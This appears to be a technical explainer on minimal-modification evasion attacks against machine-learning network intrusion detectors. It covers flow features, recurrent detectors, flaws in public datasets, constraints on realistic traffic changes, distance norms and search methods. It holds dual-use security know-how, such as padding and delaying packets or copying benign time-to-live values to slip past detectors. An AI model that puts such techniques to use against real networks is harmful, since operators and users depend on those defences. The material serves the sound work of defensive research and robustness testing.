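# Minimal-modification attacks on machine-learning intrusion detectors, and adversarial training as a defence

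## What a learned intrusion detector sees, and what evading it means

A network intrusion detector is a program or device that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks malicious. Many current detectors use a machine-learning model, trained on recorded examples of harmless and hostile traffic, to label new traffic as benign or as an attack. A small, deliberate change to the input, such as making a packet slightly longer or sending it slightly later, can reverse the model's label. Researchers first studied this weakness in spam filters and image classifiers. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the smallest permitted change that reverses the label is a minimal modification. Attackers can use such changes to evade a detector. Defenders also compute them to learn which features of the traffic a model relies on, and some then train the model on adversarial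 examples with their correct labels, which is called adversarial training.

### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

The oldest detectors compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns, or signatures. Others model normal behaviour and flag departures from it. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) explains that signature detectors raise few false alarms but become outdated and miss new attacks. Anomaly detectors can catch an unknown attack if it changes behaviour noticeably, but they raise more false alarms. Most detectors in the research on evasion are supervised classifiers, which fit neither category exactly. They are trained on both benign traffic and named attacks, and learn which combinations of measurements separate the two.

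False alarms matter more in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning, because attacks are rare. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, a survey of 89 public datasets, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) consider a case with one attack for every hundred benign samples. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign traffic produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones. Hardening a detector against evasion therefore also requires keeping false alarms low, since a model that flags all traffic is impossible to evade but useless.

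### From packets to flows

Detectors once searched the contents of packets for harmful material. Hartl, Bachl and colleagues (2020) explain in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* that encryption has largely prevented this. They built a detector for encrypted traffic around a recurrent neural network (RNN), which reads a sequence step by step. Protocols such as TLS hide a packet's contents but not its length, direction, arrival time or ports. TLS also leaves TCP flags visible, which are single-bit markers used to open, acknowledge and close a connection.

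Monitoring equipment usually groups packets into flows before a detector classifies them. A flow is the set of packets that share five values: source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. The flow ends when the connection closes or a time limit runs out. In a bidirectional flow, "forward" packets travel from the side that opened the connection, and "backward" packets come in reply.

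Take an invented flow of five packets, in which a client connects to a web server, sends a request and gets an answer:

| Packet | Direction | Length (bytes) | Gap since previous packet (ms) | TCP flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | 60 | 0 | SYN |
| 2 | backward | 60 | 20 | SYN, ACK |
| 3 | forward | 52 | 1 | ACK |
| 4 | forward | 500 | 4 | PSH, ACK |
| 5 | backward | 1,200 | 75 | PSH, ACK |

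A recurrent detector receives the flow in roughly this form. For each packet, the version by Hartl and colleagues takes the length, direction, all TCP flags and interarrival time (the gap in the fourth column). It also takes the two port numbers and the protocol, which stay the same throughout the flow.

The other kind of detector receives one row of statistics for the whole flow:

| Duration (ms) | Forward packets | Backward packets | Forward bytes | Backward bytes | Mean length (bytes) | Mean gap (ms) | Longest gap (ms) |
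|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 612 | 1,260 | 374.4 | 25 | 75 |

Real rows are longer. CICFlowMeter, a widely used tool for producing them, computes about 80 features. But even a long row loses some of the order of events. Swapping the 20 ms gap with the 75 ms gap changes two entries in the sequence but none of the numbers in the row above. If packet 5 instead arrives 10 ms later, only one entry in the sequence changes, but three numbers in the row do: duration becomes 110 ms, mean gap 27.5 ms and longest gap 85 ms. An attack that edits the row directly could change only one of those three, giving a row that no real traffic would produce.

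### Score, boundary and gradient

Whatever input it takes, a two-way classifier first computes a single number, the logit, written z(x) for an input x. The function p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1, roughly the model's estimate of the probability that the flow is an attack. The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this happens whenever z is above zero. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks.

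The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold. With two features, it would be a line or curve with attacks on one side and benign traffic on the other. With 80 features, it is a surface that can't be drawn, but distance can still be measured, and a minimal modification is the smallest permitted change that moves a given flow across the boundary.

The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each feature alone changes slightly, and its sign gives the direction of that change. Suppose a flow has a logit of 0.4, a score of about 0.60, and so counts as an attack, and the gradient for the last gap is −0.5. Features are normally scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation in the training data. Lengthening the gap by one unit should then lower the logit to about −0.1 and the score to about 0.48, so the flow would no longer count as an attack. These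 figures are approximate because a neural network is nonlinear and the gradient is accurate only for small changes. Search methods therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

Training uses the same calculus to adjust the model's weights and reduce its errors, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic, 2018) uses gradients to explain a detector's mistakes, with a method that works on any classifier whose loss has a gradient with respect to its inputs. Decision trees have no useful gradient because their output jumps from one value to another. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes that attacks on collections of trees therefore need dedicated methods or trial-and-error search.

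### How a recurrent detector remembers

The usual recurrent designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit). An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from packet to packet: a cell state c, which serves as its memory, and a hidden state h, which it exposes to the rest of the network. When packet t arrives, the LSTM combines the packet's features with the previous hidden state and computes three gates, each with values between 0 and 1, together with a list of candidate values g. It then updates its memory:

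c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate it adds, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory it outputs. Each gate multiplies entry by entry, so the network can hold one item for hundreds of packets while it overwrites another at every step. A GRU works similarly but has two gates and a single state, which makes it somewhat smaller.

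A final layer turns h(t) into a score at every packet. In the invented flow, the network would have given four scores before the server's answer arrived, while a detector that needs the completed row would have had no input until the flow ended. Early scoring was a main reason for the design by Hartl and colleagues, which stacks three LSTM layers of 512 units each. The memory also matters for evasion, because a change to packet 1 alters the state at every later step, so the gradient of the score at packet 5 has entries for all five packets.

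Judged per flow, the LSTM detector reached 99.7% accuracy on the dataset CIC-IDS-2017 and 98.3% on UNSW-NB15, close to the accuracy of a conventional network that sees whole flows. High accuracy is easy to reach on UNSW-NB15 because, by the paper's counts, only about 3.6% of its flows are attacks, so labelling every flow benign would score about 96.4%. The detector found 72.6% of the attack flows there, and 78.6% of its alarms were correct. An evasion experiment on that dataset therefore starts with a detector that already misses more than a quarter of the attacks when nobody is trying to evade it.

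### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Evasion means changing malicious traffic so that a trained model classifies it as benign. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns the wrong behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places poisoning at training and evasion at deployment in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Backdoor attacks need access at both stages, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and presents it again at deployment. An evader doesn't alter the model, controls only some of the traffic, and can change that traffic only in ways that keep the attack working.

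The difficulty of evading a detector depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute exact gradients. Few real intruders have this much knowledge, but researchers study the case because, according to NIST, it lets them test a system against worst-case adversaries and evaluate defences.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by changing an input slightly and measuring how the score changes. If they include only verdicts, the attacker can still trace the decision boundary by trial and error. NIST reports that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, but it is describing a cloud service that replies to each customer. An intrusion detector sends its alarms to its operator,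 so an outsider has to infer the verdict from effects such as a blocked connection, and a thousand failed attempts would be conspicuous.

A transfer attack avoids or reduces queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it with white-box access, and tries them on the real target. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to learn overlapping boundaries. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge of the detector, and might know which features it uses but not its parameters. NIST describes that assumption as important in cybersecurity, where a separate program extracts features before any model runs.

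Real attackers may not bother to compute minimal modifications. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain, they found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. Minimal modifications are therefore better evidence of a model's weak points than of what intruders currently do.

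### The public datasets and their faults

Companies rarely publish their traffic, which may reveal private communications, so most research relies on recordings from test networks. Three datasets recur in the work on evasion. The figures are from Goldschmidt and Chudá, who downloaded and examined the data themselves:

| Dataset | Traffic recorded | Size | Columns per record | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
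| NSL-KDD | 1998 | 126,000 training and 22,500 test records | 43 | 32 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 187 million packets, 2.54 million flows | 49 | 9 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 2017 | 56.4 million packets, 3.1 million flows | 79 | 14 |

**NSL-KDD** was released in 2009, but its data come from a 1998 exercise funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a test network imitated an Air Force base. A data-mining contest turned the recorded traffic into the KDD Cup 99 dataset. Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues selected a cleaner subset in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* and named it NSL-KDD. Each record describes one connection with 41 features and a label. IEEE's *NSL-KDD* groups the attacks into four families: denial of service, probing, remote access to a local account, and escalation to administrator rights.

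The cleaning removed duplicate records but did not fix flaws in the underlying traffic. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) lists researcher John McHugh's objections to the DARPA data, including its unrealistic network architecture and overtly synthetic traffic. NSL-KDD also includes data from the attacked computer, such as the number of operations performed as administrator, which nobody can read from encrypted packets. It contains finished records but no packets, so it cannot be used to train a detector that reads packets in order. Goldschmidt and Chudá found it in only three of 45 papers from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. It remains useful mainly for understanding earlier experiments.

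**UNSW-NB15** was a reaction to the narrow range of attacks in those older collections, according to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). Its attack traffic came from a commercial traffic generator, which left identifiable traces. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) could separate benign from malicious traffic with 98% accuracy using only the protocol and the time-to-live value. Time-to-live is a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one. Its starting value depends on the operating system, and the attacked machines in UNSW-NB15 ran a different mix of systems from the machines that received ordinary traffic, so the counter reflects the test set-up rather than the attacks.

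This fault undermines evasion research. Flood and colleagues compared AJSMA, a published white-box attack that respects a set of rules about valid traffic, with a trick that needs no gradients and gives every attack flow the protocol and time-to-live values of benign traffic. The published rules allowed changing both values. AJSMA evaded every network it was computed on, but its average success fell to 79% on other networks and to about 17% on decision trees. The trick succeeded every time on all of them. Flood and colleagues concluded that UNSW-NB15 cannot support a worthwhile comparison between attack methods. Hartl and colleagues left time-to-live out of their detector because they expected it to cause unwanted behaviour, so their results avoid the worst of the problem, though their features still include the protocol.

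**CIC-IDS-2017** has been scrutinised most closely, partly because it is so widely used. It appeared in 29% of the conference papers that Goldschmidt and Chudá counted, more than any other public dataset. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) re-examined the packets and found that CICFlowMeter ended TCP flows too early. A FIN flag means that one side has finished sending, and the connection closes only when both sides have sent one. The tool closed the flow at the first FIN, and the leftover packets became separate flows with the original label. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset.

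The labels had a separate problem, because the creators had marked traffic as malicious whenever it passed between an attacker's and a victim's address during a given period, even if no attack took place. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and set aside those in which the attacking side sent no data, the class of web password-guessing attacks shrank from 1,507 flows to 151 and botnet traffic from 1,956 to 738. On the original data, the model had learned to recognise failed connections. Overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after the corrections, so the problem was not visible from accuracy alone, but the score for botnet traffic, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, rose from 0.60 to 0.99.

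Other groups have since found more errors. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the review to the dataset's 2018 successor, and Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, found faults in both the labels and the packet capture. Corrected versions exist, but most users in the survey by Goldschmidt and Chudá still worked with the original. The corrected data also contain few examples of some attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release. Of the 1,715,197 remaining flows, 104 were web attacks and 11 were Heartbleed, an attack on a well-known flaw in encryption software.

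Studies can use different data under the same dataset name. Hartl and colleagues report that infiltration attacks make up 3.30% of more than two million flows in CIC-IDS-2017, or at least 66,000 flows. Engelen and colleagues' reconstruction of the public release has 36. Hartl's group extracted its own flows from the packets and probably also used a different labelling rule. Extracting the flows separately may have avoided the FIN error, but it cannot fix attacks that were carried out badly or repeated thousands of times on the test network.

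Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS-2017 requested the same default web page. Flood and colleagues found that in 97% of these flows the server's reply was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, a size absent from the benign traffic. A model can score almost perfectly by learning that one number, but a modest change in size would then move an attack outside the range it learned to detect. Flood and colleagues tested this kind of fragility on an older dataset from the same institute, using a simple classifier that detected password guessing almost perfectly. Its score fell quickly when they changed the number of bytes sent and received, without using gradients or a search to guide the changes.

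## Deciding which changes are possible and how to measure their size

The smallest change depends on which changes a tester permits and how the tester measures their size. Both choices are fairly easy for images, but the conventions used there don't work for network traffic. An attack on an image may alter any pixel as long as its value stays between 0 and 255, and researchers keep the overall change too small for a person to notice.

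Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019), in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, list three differences between modifying images and modifying network traffic. An image with an altered pixel is still an image, but an altered packet header can break the connection. Pixels can change independently of one another, while traffic features often can't. An attacker can change every pixel in an image, but many traffic features come from packets that the victim sends. Modified traffic should be judged by whether the attack still works rather than by visual similarity, since observing traffic bit by bit is rarely practical, as *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security* (2019) points out. A modified port scan, for example, must still scan the victim's ports.

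### Five kinds of constraint

Attackers cannot control some features at all. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) considers an attacker who controls the sending side of a flow. It sorts the features of five datasets by how much control this attacker has over them. The attacker sets 20 of NSL-KDD's 41 features directly, such as bytes sent, and influences 9 indirectly. The other 12, such as bytes received, depend on the victim, the network or the monitoring equipment. The attacker directly sets 15 of the 41 features Li uses from UNSW-NB15, and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The sorting takes judgement; for example, Li counts the gaps between packets in CIC-IDS-2018 as only indirectly controllable, but Hartl and colleagues let their attacker lengthen gaps directly.

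Other features can move in only one direction. An attacker can pad a packet or wait before sending it, but can't remove data that the attack needs.

Every value must also be one that real equipment could record, so packet counts must be whole numbers. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, note that a TCP packet can't exceed 64 kilobytes and that some flow-recording tools have a fixed maximum flow duration.

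Categories cause a different problem, because models usually receive them as several columns of zeros and ones. In NSL-KDD the protocol becomes three columns, for TCP, UDP and ICMP, and exactly one of them must equal 1. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can produce a flow that is 0.7 TCP and 0.3 UDP. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, also check that the categories are compatible. A TCP flow must have a service that runs over TCP, such as SSH.

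The last kind of constraint is arithmetic. The mean gap in a flow equals its duration divided by the number of packets minus one, so an attack can't choose all three freely. Rates work in the same way. Take an invented flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes that lasts 2 seconds, and suppose the model's gradient indicates that a lower byte rate would look more benign:

| | Packets | Bytes | Duration (s) | Bytes per second | Mean gap (s) |
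|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original flow | 10 | 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 | 0.22 |
| Rate halved alone | 10 | 5,000 | 2 | 1,250 | 0.22 |
| Flow stretched to 4 seconds | 10 | 5,000 | 4 | 1,250 | 0.44 |

The middle row cannot describe a real flow, because 5,000 bytes in 2 seconds is always 2,500 bytes per second. The bottom row reaches the same rate with consistent values. Halving the bytes would also keep the values consistent, but the attacker would have to send half as much data, and the attack might fail.

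Freezing the features an attacker can't set directly does not prevent rows whose values contradict each other, and can even create them. In UNSW-NB15, Li's attack may change the number of bytes sent but not the sending rate, so the row contradicts itself unless the duration changes in proportion. Li calls this kind of restriction necessary but not sufficient, and adds that it permits fractional packet counts and does not check that the attack still works.

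A better method is to let the attack change only independent features and then recalculate the rest. Hashemi and colleagues sort flow features into four groups for this purpose:

- features of the victim's packets, which stay fixed
- features the attacker can change independently, such as the number of forward packets
- features that follow from the independent ones by a formula, such as the mean forward packet length
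- features that depend on the whole sequence of packets, such as a standard deviation

No formula can update the features that depend on the whole sequence. Suppose the nine gaps in the 2-second flow were all equal. If the attacker stretched the flow to 4 seconds by doubling every gap, the standard deviation of the gaps would stay at zero. Pausing once for 2 extra seconds would give the same duration, rate and mean gap, but a standard deviation of about 0.63 seconds. The tester needs the packets to know which value is right. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that earlier work on universal perturbations, single changes meant to work on many inputs, had ignored the exact arithmetic between features.

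### Three rules for packet sequences

A recurrent detector that reads raw lengths and gaps avoids most of these links, because totals, rates and averages never appear in its input.

Hartl and colleagues allowed their attacker to change only packet lengths and interarrival times. They excluded most other features, such as TCP flags, because changing them might violate the protocol and make communication fail. They then set three rules:

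1. Only packets that the attacker sends may change, because the attacker has no control over the victim's. Botnet and backdoor traffic is an exception, since the attacker controls both ends.
2. Packets may not become smaller, because a smaller packet would carry less information.
3. Interarrival times may not become shorter, because the data might then have to travel faster than is physically possible. Some reductions would be legitimate, but working out which is complicated, so Hartl and colleagues ruled out all of them.

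Suppose the client is the attacker in the five-packet web request from the previous section. It can lengthen packets 1, 3 and 4 and delay packets 3 and 4, which gives it five numbers to change, and it can only increase them. The server's packets keep their lengths of 60 and 1,200 bytes and their gaps of 20 and 75 milliseconds.

These rules are stricter than real traffic requires. Hashemi and colleagues also let an attacker split one packet's data across several smaller packets, shorten some delays, and insert packets that the victim ignores. A detector that withstands every change Hartl and colleagues allow could therefore still fail against an attacker who splits packets. The rules are too loose in other respects. Hartl and colleagues set no upper limit on packet length, although an ordinary Ethernet link carries packets of at most 1,500 bytes, and they assume that the server replies in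 the same way to a longer or later request.

### Norms and scaling

Once the permitted changes are settled, the tester needs a single number for the size of each one. Write δᵢ for the change to feature i, in whatever units the model receives. The four usual norms can rank the same two changes differently:

| Norm | Definition | One gap lengthened by 1.2 units | Four gaps lengthened by 0.4 units each |
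|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of \|δᵢ\| | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of δᵢ² | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| L-infinity | largest \|δᵢ\| | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The single delay is the smaller change by L0 and L1, while the four short delays are smaller by L2 and L-infinity. Hartl and colleagues chose L1 because they thought it best represented practically relevant differences between flows. Their rules only allow delays to grow, so the L1 size of the timing changes is the total delay the attacker adds, in scaled units. An L-infinity limit does not restrict how many packets change, so a limit of 0.4 units would let the attacker add that much delay before every packet they send in a thousand-packet flow.

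Norms are harder to interpret when the input is a row of flow statistics. The attacker took one action, stretching the 2-second flow, but it changed the duration, the rate and the mean gap. Its L0 size is therefore 3 in that short table and would be larger in a row of 80 features.

The ranking also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose that either of two changes would reverse a verdict, one a delay of 1 second and the other 250 bytes of padding. Suppose too that in the training data gaps have a standard deviation of 1 second and a range of 100 seconds, and that packet lengths have a standard deviation of 500 bytes and a range of 1,500 bytes:

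| Scaling | Size of the delay | Size of the padding | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with time in seconds | 1 | 250 | delay |
| None, with time in milliseconds | 1,000 | 250 | padding |
| Divide by standard deviation | 1 | 0.5 | padding |
| Divide by range | 0.01 | 0.17 | delay |

The traffic and the model's classifications are the same across these rows. Dividing by the range is especially sensitive to outliers, because one very long pause in the training data makes every ordinary delay look tiny. Hartl and colleagues scaled by standard deviation and Li scaled by range, so their distances are not comparable.

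A limit that sounds small can also allow large changes. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes changes of up to 0.1 in normalised units as modest adjustments that an attacker could plausibly make. If durations in a dataset range from 0 to 120 seconds and are scaled to between 0 and 1, a change of 0.1 is 12 seconds, six times the length of the invented flow. A tester should convert any reported change back into seconds or bytes before judging its size.

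An alternative is to measure the attacker's overhead directly. Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, limit the number of added packets and the total running time, both relative to the original traffic. Their stricter limits allow one added packet for every five originals and twice the original time. Their looser limits allow one added packet for every two originals, and five times the original time. They also argue that overhead in traffic correlates with distance between feature vectors, which makes a norm a usable but rough proxy for overhead.

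### Feature space and traffic space

A feature-space attack edits the numbers that the model receives, while a traffic-space attack alters the packets from which the detector's software computes those numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a literal feature-space attack on a working detector would require tampering with the software that turns packets into features. An intruder with that much access would have easier ways to avoid detection.

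Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the most general account of the gap. They call the world of real objects the "problem space", and for a network detector this is traffic space. Their own experiments are on Android malware, but the definitions carry over. Let z be the original traffic and φ the program that extracts features, so that the model receives x = φ(z). A feature-space attack finds a change δ such that the model calls x + δ benign. The attacker then needs some transformation T of the traffic for which φ(T(z)) equals x + δ. Usually none is available, and the best the attacker can do is

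φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η is a set of side effects, meaning changes to features that the attacker did not want but had to accept to keep the traffic valid. Suppose the aim is to lower the mean packet length in the 10-packet flow. Adding ten packets of 40 bytes lowers it from 500 to 270 bytes, but also doubles the packet count, adds 400 bytes and changes the gaps.

The attacker can't simply invert φ, the mapping from packets to features, because many packet sequences produce the same features and many combinations of feature values match no possible sequence. Extraction software also counts and sorts, and these operations have no useful gradient, so the model's gradient can be used to adjust the features but not, directly, the packets.

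Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs such an attack to state four things: which transformations are available, what behaviour must survive, whether the result looks plausible to a human analyst, and whether it withstands ordinary preprocessing. Hashemi and colleagues give a network example of preprocessing, the traffic normaliser, which cleans up irregular packets before they reach the detector and the victim. It would defeat many inserted decoy packets but not delays or splitting. However, few networks use normalisers because they slow traffic and interfere with diagnostic tools.

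Two theorems in the paper connect the feature space and the traffic space. A traffic-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the constraints that real traffic imposes. A feature-space attack under those constraints implies a traffic-space attack if the attacker also knows how to produce any permitted feature change exactly. A defender who could prove that no permitted feature change reverses the verdict would therefore also rule out traffic-space attacks, provided the constraints permitted everything real traffic can do. Finding a feature-space attack does not by itself prove that a traffic-space attack exists, because side effects may undo it.

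Minimal modifications are especially vulnerable to side effects because they stop just past the decision boundary. Pierazzi and colleagues show that side effects can never improve an attack that has already pushed the score as far as the constraints allow. Near the boundary, side effects may help or hurt, and the attacker can't tell which in advance. Researchers compensate by going a little further past the boundary. Hashemi and colleagues keep modifying the traffic until the score is clearly below the alarm threshold. Hartl and colleagues require the model to give a 55% probability that the traffic is benign, instead of 50%, because the network between attacker and victim randomly varies the gaps between packets.

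### How many feature-space attacks survive

Grini and colleagues come closest to counting invalid adversarial examples directly. They ran seven standard attack algorithms against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, then discarded results that broke their rules about categories and binary values. Up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples were invalid, depending on the algorithm. Algorithms that change every feature produced many invalid examples, while the one that looks for the least distorted example produced the fewest. For most of the algorithms, filtering reduced a measure of the damage to the classifier by between 52% and nearly 100%.

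These figures don't show that 80% of attack flows are safe from evasion, because the algorithms searched without constraints and the filter removed invalid answers afterwards. A search that applied the constraints from the start might have found a valid change for many of the same flows. The unconstrained search may also explain why four of the seven algorithms produced no valid examples when computed on a convolutional network, though Grini and colleagues suggest that complex models resist constrained attacks better. On the other hand, the published filter does not check arithmetic links such as the one between bytes, duration and rate, so some examples that passed may still be impossible. NSL-KDD contains no packets to check them against.

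Hashemi and colleagues tested three anomaly detectors on CIC-IDS-2017, with full knowledge of each model and thresholds that produced false alarms on 10% of benign traffic:

| Detector | What the attack changed | Attacks detected before | Attacks detected after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | packets | 43.6% | 16.6% |
| DAGMM | flow features | 60.8% | 35.2% |
| BiGAN-based | flow features | 49.3% | 35.7% |

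For Kitsune, which scores each packet as it arrives, they delayed packets by up to 15 seconds, split them and inserted new ones. For the two flow-based detectors, they changed only the features, and they acknowledge that some of the altered features may not correspond to any real packet sequence. They therefore describe those detection rates as lower bounds on robustness, and leave a tool for converting the features back into packets to future work. The attack that altered packets caused the largest average fall in detection rate, so restricting an attacker to real packet operations does not by itself protect a detector. However, all three detectors were already weak before the attacks.

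Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report a case in which the conversion to packets failed. They used an existing attack, PANDA, which represents 235 packets as an image and changes only the part that encodes interarrival times. The image can be converted back into packets, so the attack should have carried over to traffic. In memory, the changes clearly shifted the detector's score. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the modified traffic as an ordinary capture file and read it back, the score returned almost to its original malicious value. The file format rounds times to whole microseconds and timestamps have to move forward, which partly undid the changes. A tester can check any timing attack by saving and rereading the modified traffic in this way, without sending a packet.

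Attacks that modify traffic from the start do considerably better. Han and colleagues kept all the original packets in order, but changed the gaps between them and inserted extra ones, without knowing the detector's model or seeing its output. When they knew the features and used the higher budget, Kitsune missed more than 97% of the malicious traffic it had previously detected in three of six attack scenarios, and more than 70% in five. In the sixth, a distributed denial-of-service attack, it missed 56%. The malicious score of that traffic fell by over 99.99%, but the traffic had started so far from benign that much of it stayed above the threshold. When they didn't know the features, Kitsune missed between 33% and 83%.

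The same method was less effective against detectors that use CICFlowMeter's flow statistics. Across six models and two kinds of attack traffic, it hid between 26% and 50% of the detected traffic in eleven of the twelve combinations and 85% in the other. When Han and colleagues replayed the modified traffic on a test network, the attacks achieved the same final effect in every scenario, although the denial-of-service attacks sent less traffic per second. These results are strong evidence that evasion is possible in real traffic, but they don't give a survival rate for feature-space attacks. Han and colleagues left those attacks out of the comparison because they produce no traffic to test.

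How realistic an attack is depends on the attacker's power as well as on whether the packets are valid. Apruzzese and colleagues assess that power on five points: the training data, the feature set, the trained model, feedback about the detector's verdicts, and whether the attacker changes traffic or features. In their most realistic case, the attacker alters traffic, guesses some of the features, and has no feedback and no access to the training data. Their survey of research up to March 2021 found few studies that altered traffic. One of these, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, came close to the most realistic case and reduced detection from 99.9% to 70% by modifying packet contents.

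Attacks succeed less often when the attacker knows less about the detector. In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, Zolbayar (2022) trained a neural network to generate adversarial flows within constraints on their features. On average, 99% succeeded with full knowledge of the detector, 85% without it, and 70% under a more restricted form of black-box access. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that can change only outgoing packets as they are sent, so it must predict the finished flow. It still evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

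Many current evaluations still change features freely. All five attacks in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) do so, although the paper notes that some traffic features are fixed functions of others and that violating these relationships creates records no real flow could produce. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also leave out protocol constraints. They describe their results as vulnerabilities of the model, not as evidence that an attacker could generate the traffic.

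## Searching for the smallest change

Once a tester has decided which changes to permit and how to measure them, finding a minimal modification is an optimisation problem. Take a detector that raises an alarm when its logit z is above zero, and an attack flow x that it correctly flags. Writing ‖δ‖ for the size of the change δ in the chosen norm, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖

subject to z(x + δ) ≤ 0, with x + δ permitted

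Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) states the problem this way for images, where the only limits are the lowest and highest pixel values. Marino and colleagues solve nearly the same problem for an intrusion detector, but they weight the distance and take the limits from the training data.

Many well-known attacks solve a different problem. They fix a budget ε in advance and look for the change within it that makes the model most wrong:

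maximise loss(x + δ)

subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with x + δ permitted

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. This search does not favour smaller changes, so the change it finds usually uses the whole budget, even when a tenth of that budget would have changed the detector's classification.

A tester who knows the smallest distance for every flow also knows how many flows the detector would miss at any budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting this as a curve, because results at a single budget can be misleading. Suppose four attack flows have smallest distances of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on detector A, and 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0 on detector B. At a budget of 0.3, A catches all four flows and B only two. At a budget of 0.8, A catches none and B still catches two. Rankings of real image classifiers also depend on the budget. When Scionis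 and colleagues varied it, 17 of the 20 models they tested on one dataset moved at least five places in the L2 ranking.

### A linear detector

A linear detector has an exact solution, which makes it a useful check on the search methods. Suppose it has three features with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and an attack flow has a logit of 1.5. After a change δ, the logit is

z = 1.5 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃

and the change has to bring it down to zero. The best way to do so depends on the norm:

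| Norm | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| L2 | −0.571 | +0.286 | −0.143 | 0.655 |
| L-infinity | −0.429 | +0.429 | −0.429 | 0.429 |

L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, so the smallest attack changes only the feature with the largest weight, and the distance is 1.5 / 2. Under L2, the shortest line to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the changes are proportional to the weights, and the distance is 1.5 / √(2² + 1² + 0.5²). Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so the attacker can move every feature by that same amount without increasing the distance, which is 1.5 / (2 + 1 + 0.5). L0 doesn't give a unique answer here, because changing any one of the three features far enough could reverse the verdict.

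Now suppose that features may only increase, like the packet lengths and delays in the previous section. Raising feature 1 or 3 makes the flow look more like an attack, so the smallest change that works, in all three norms, is to raise feature 2 by 1.5. This is more than twice the unconstrained L2 distance. If feature 2 described the victim's packets, no permitted change would work.

A neural network has no such formula, so attackers and testers have to search. These are the methods that recur in the work on intrusion detectors:

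| Method | Aim | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | raise the error within a budget, in one step | L-infinity |
| Projected gradient descent | raise the error within a budget, in many steps | L-infinity or L2 |
| Saliency map (JSMA) | reverse the verdict by changing few features | L0 |
| DeepFool | reach the boundary by a short route | L2 |
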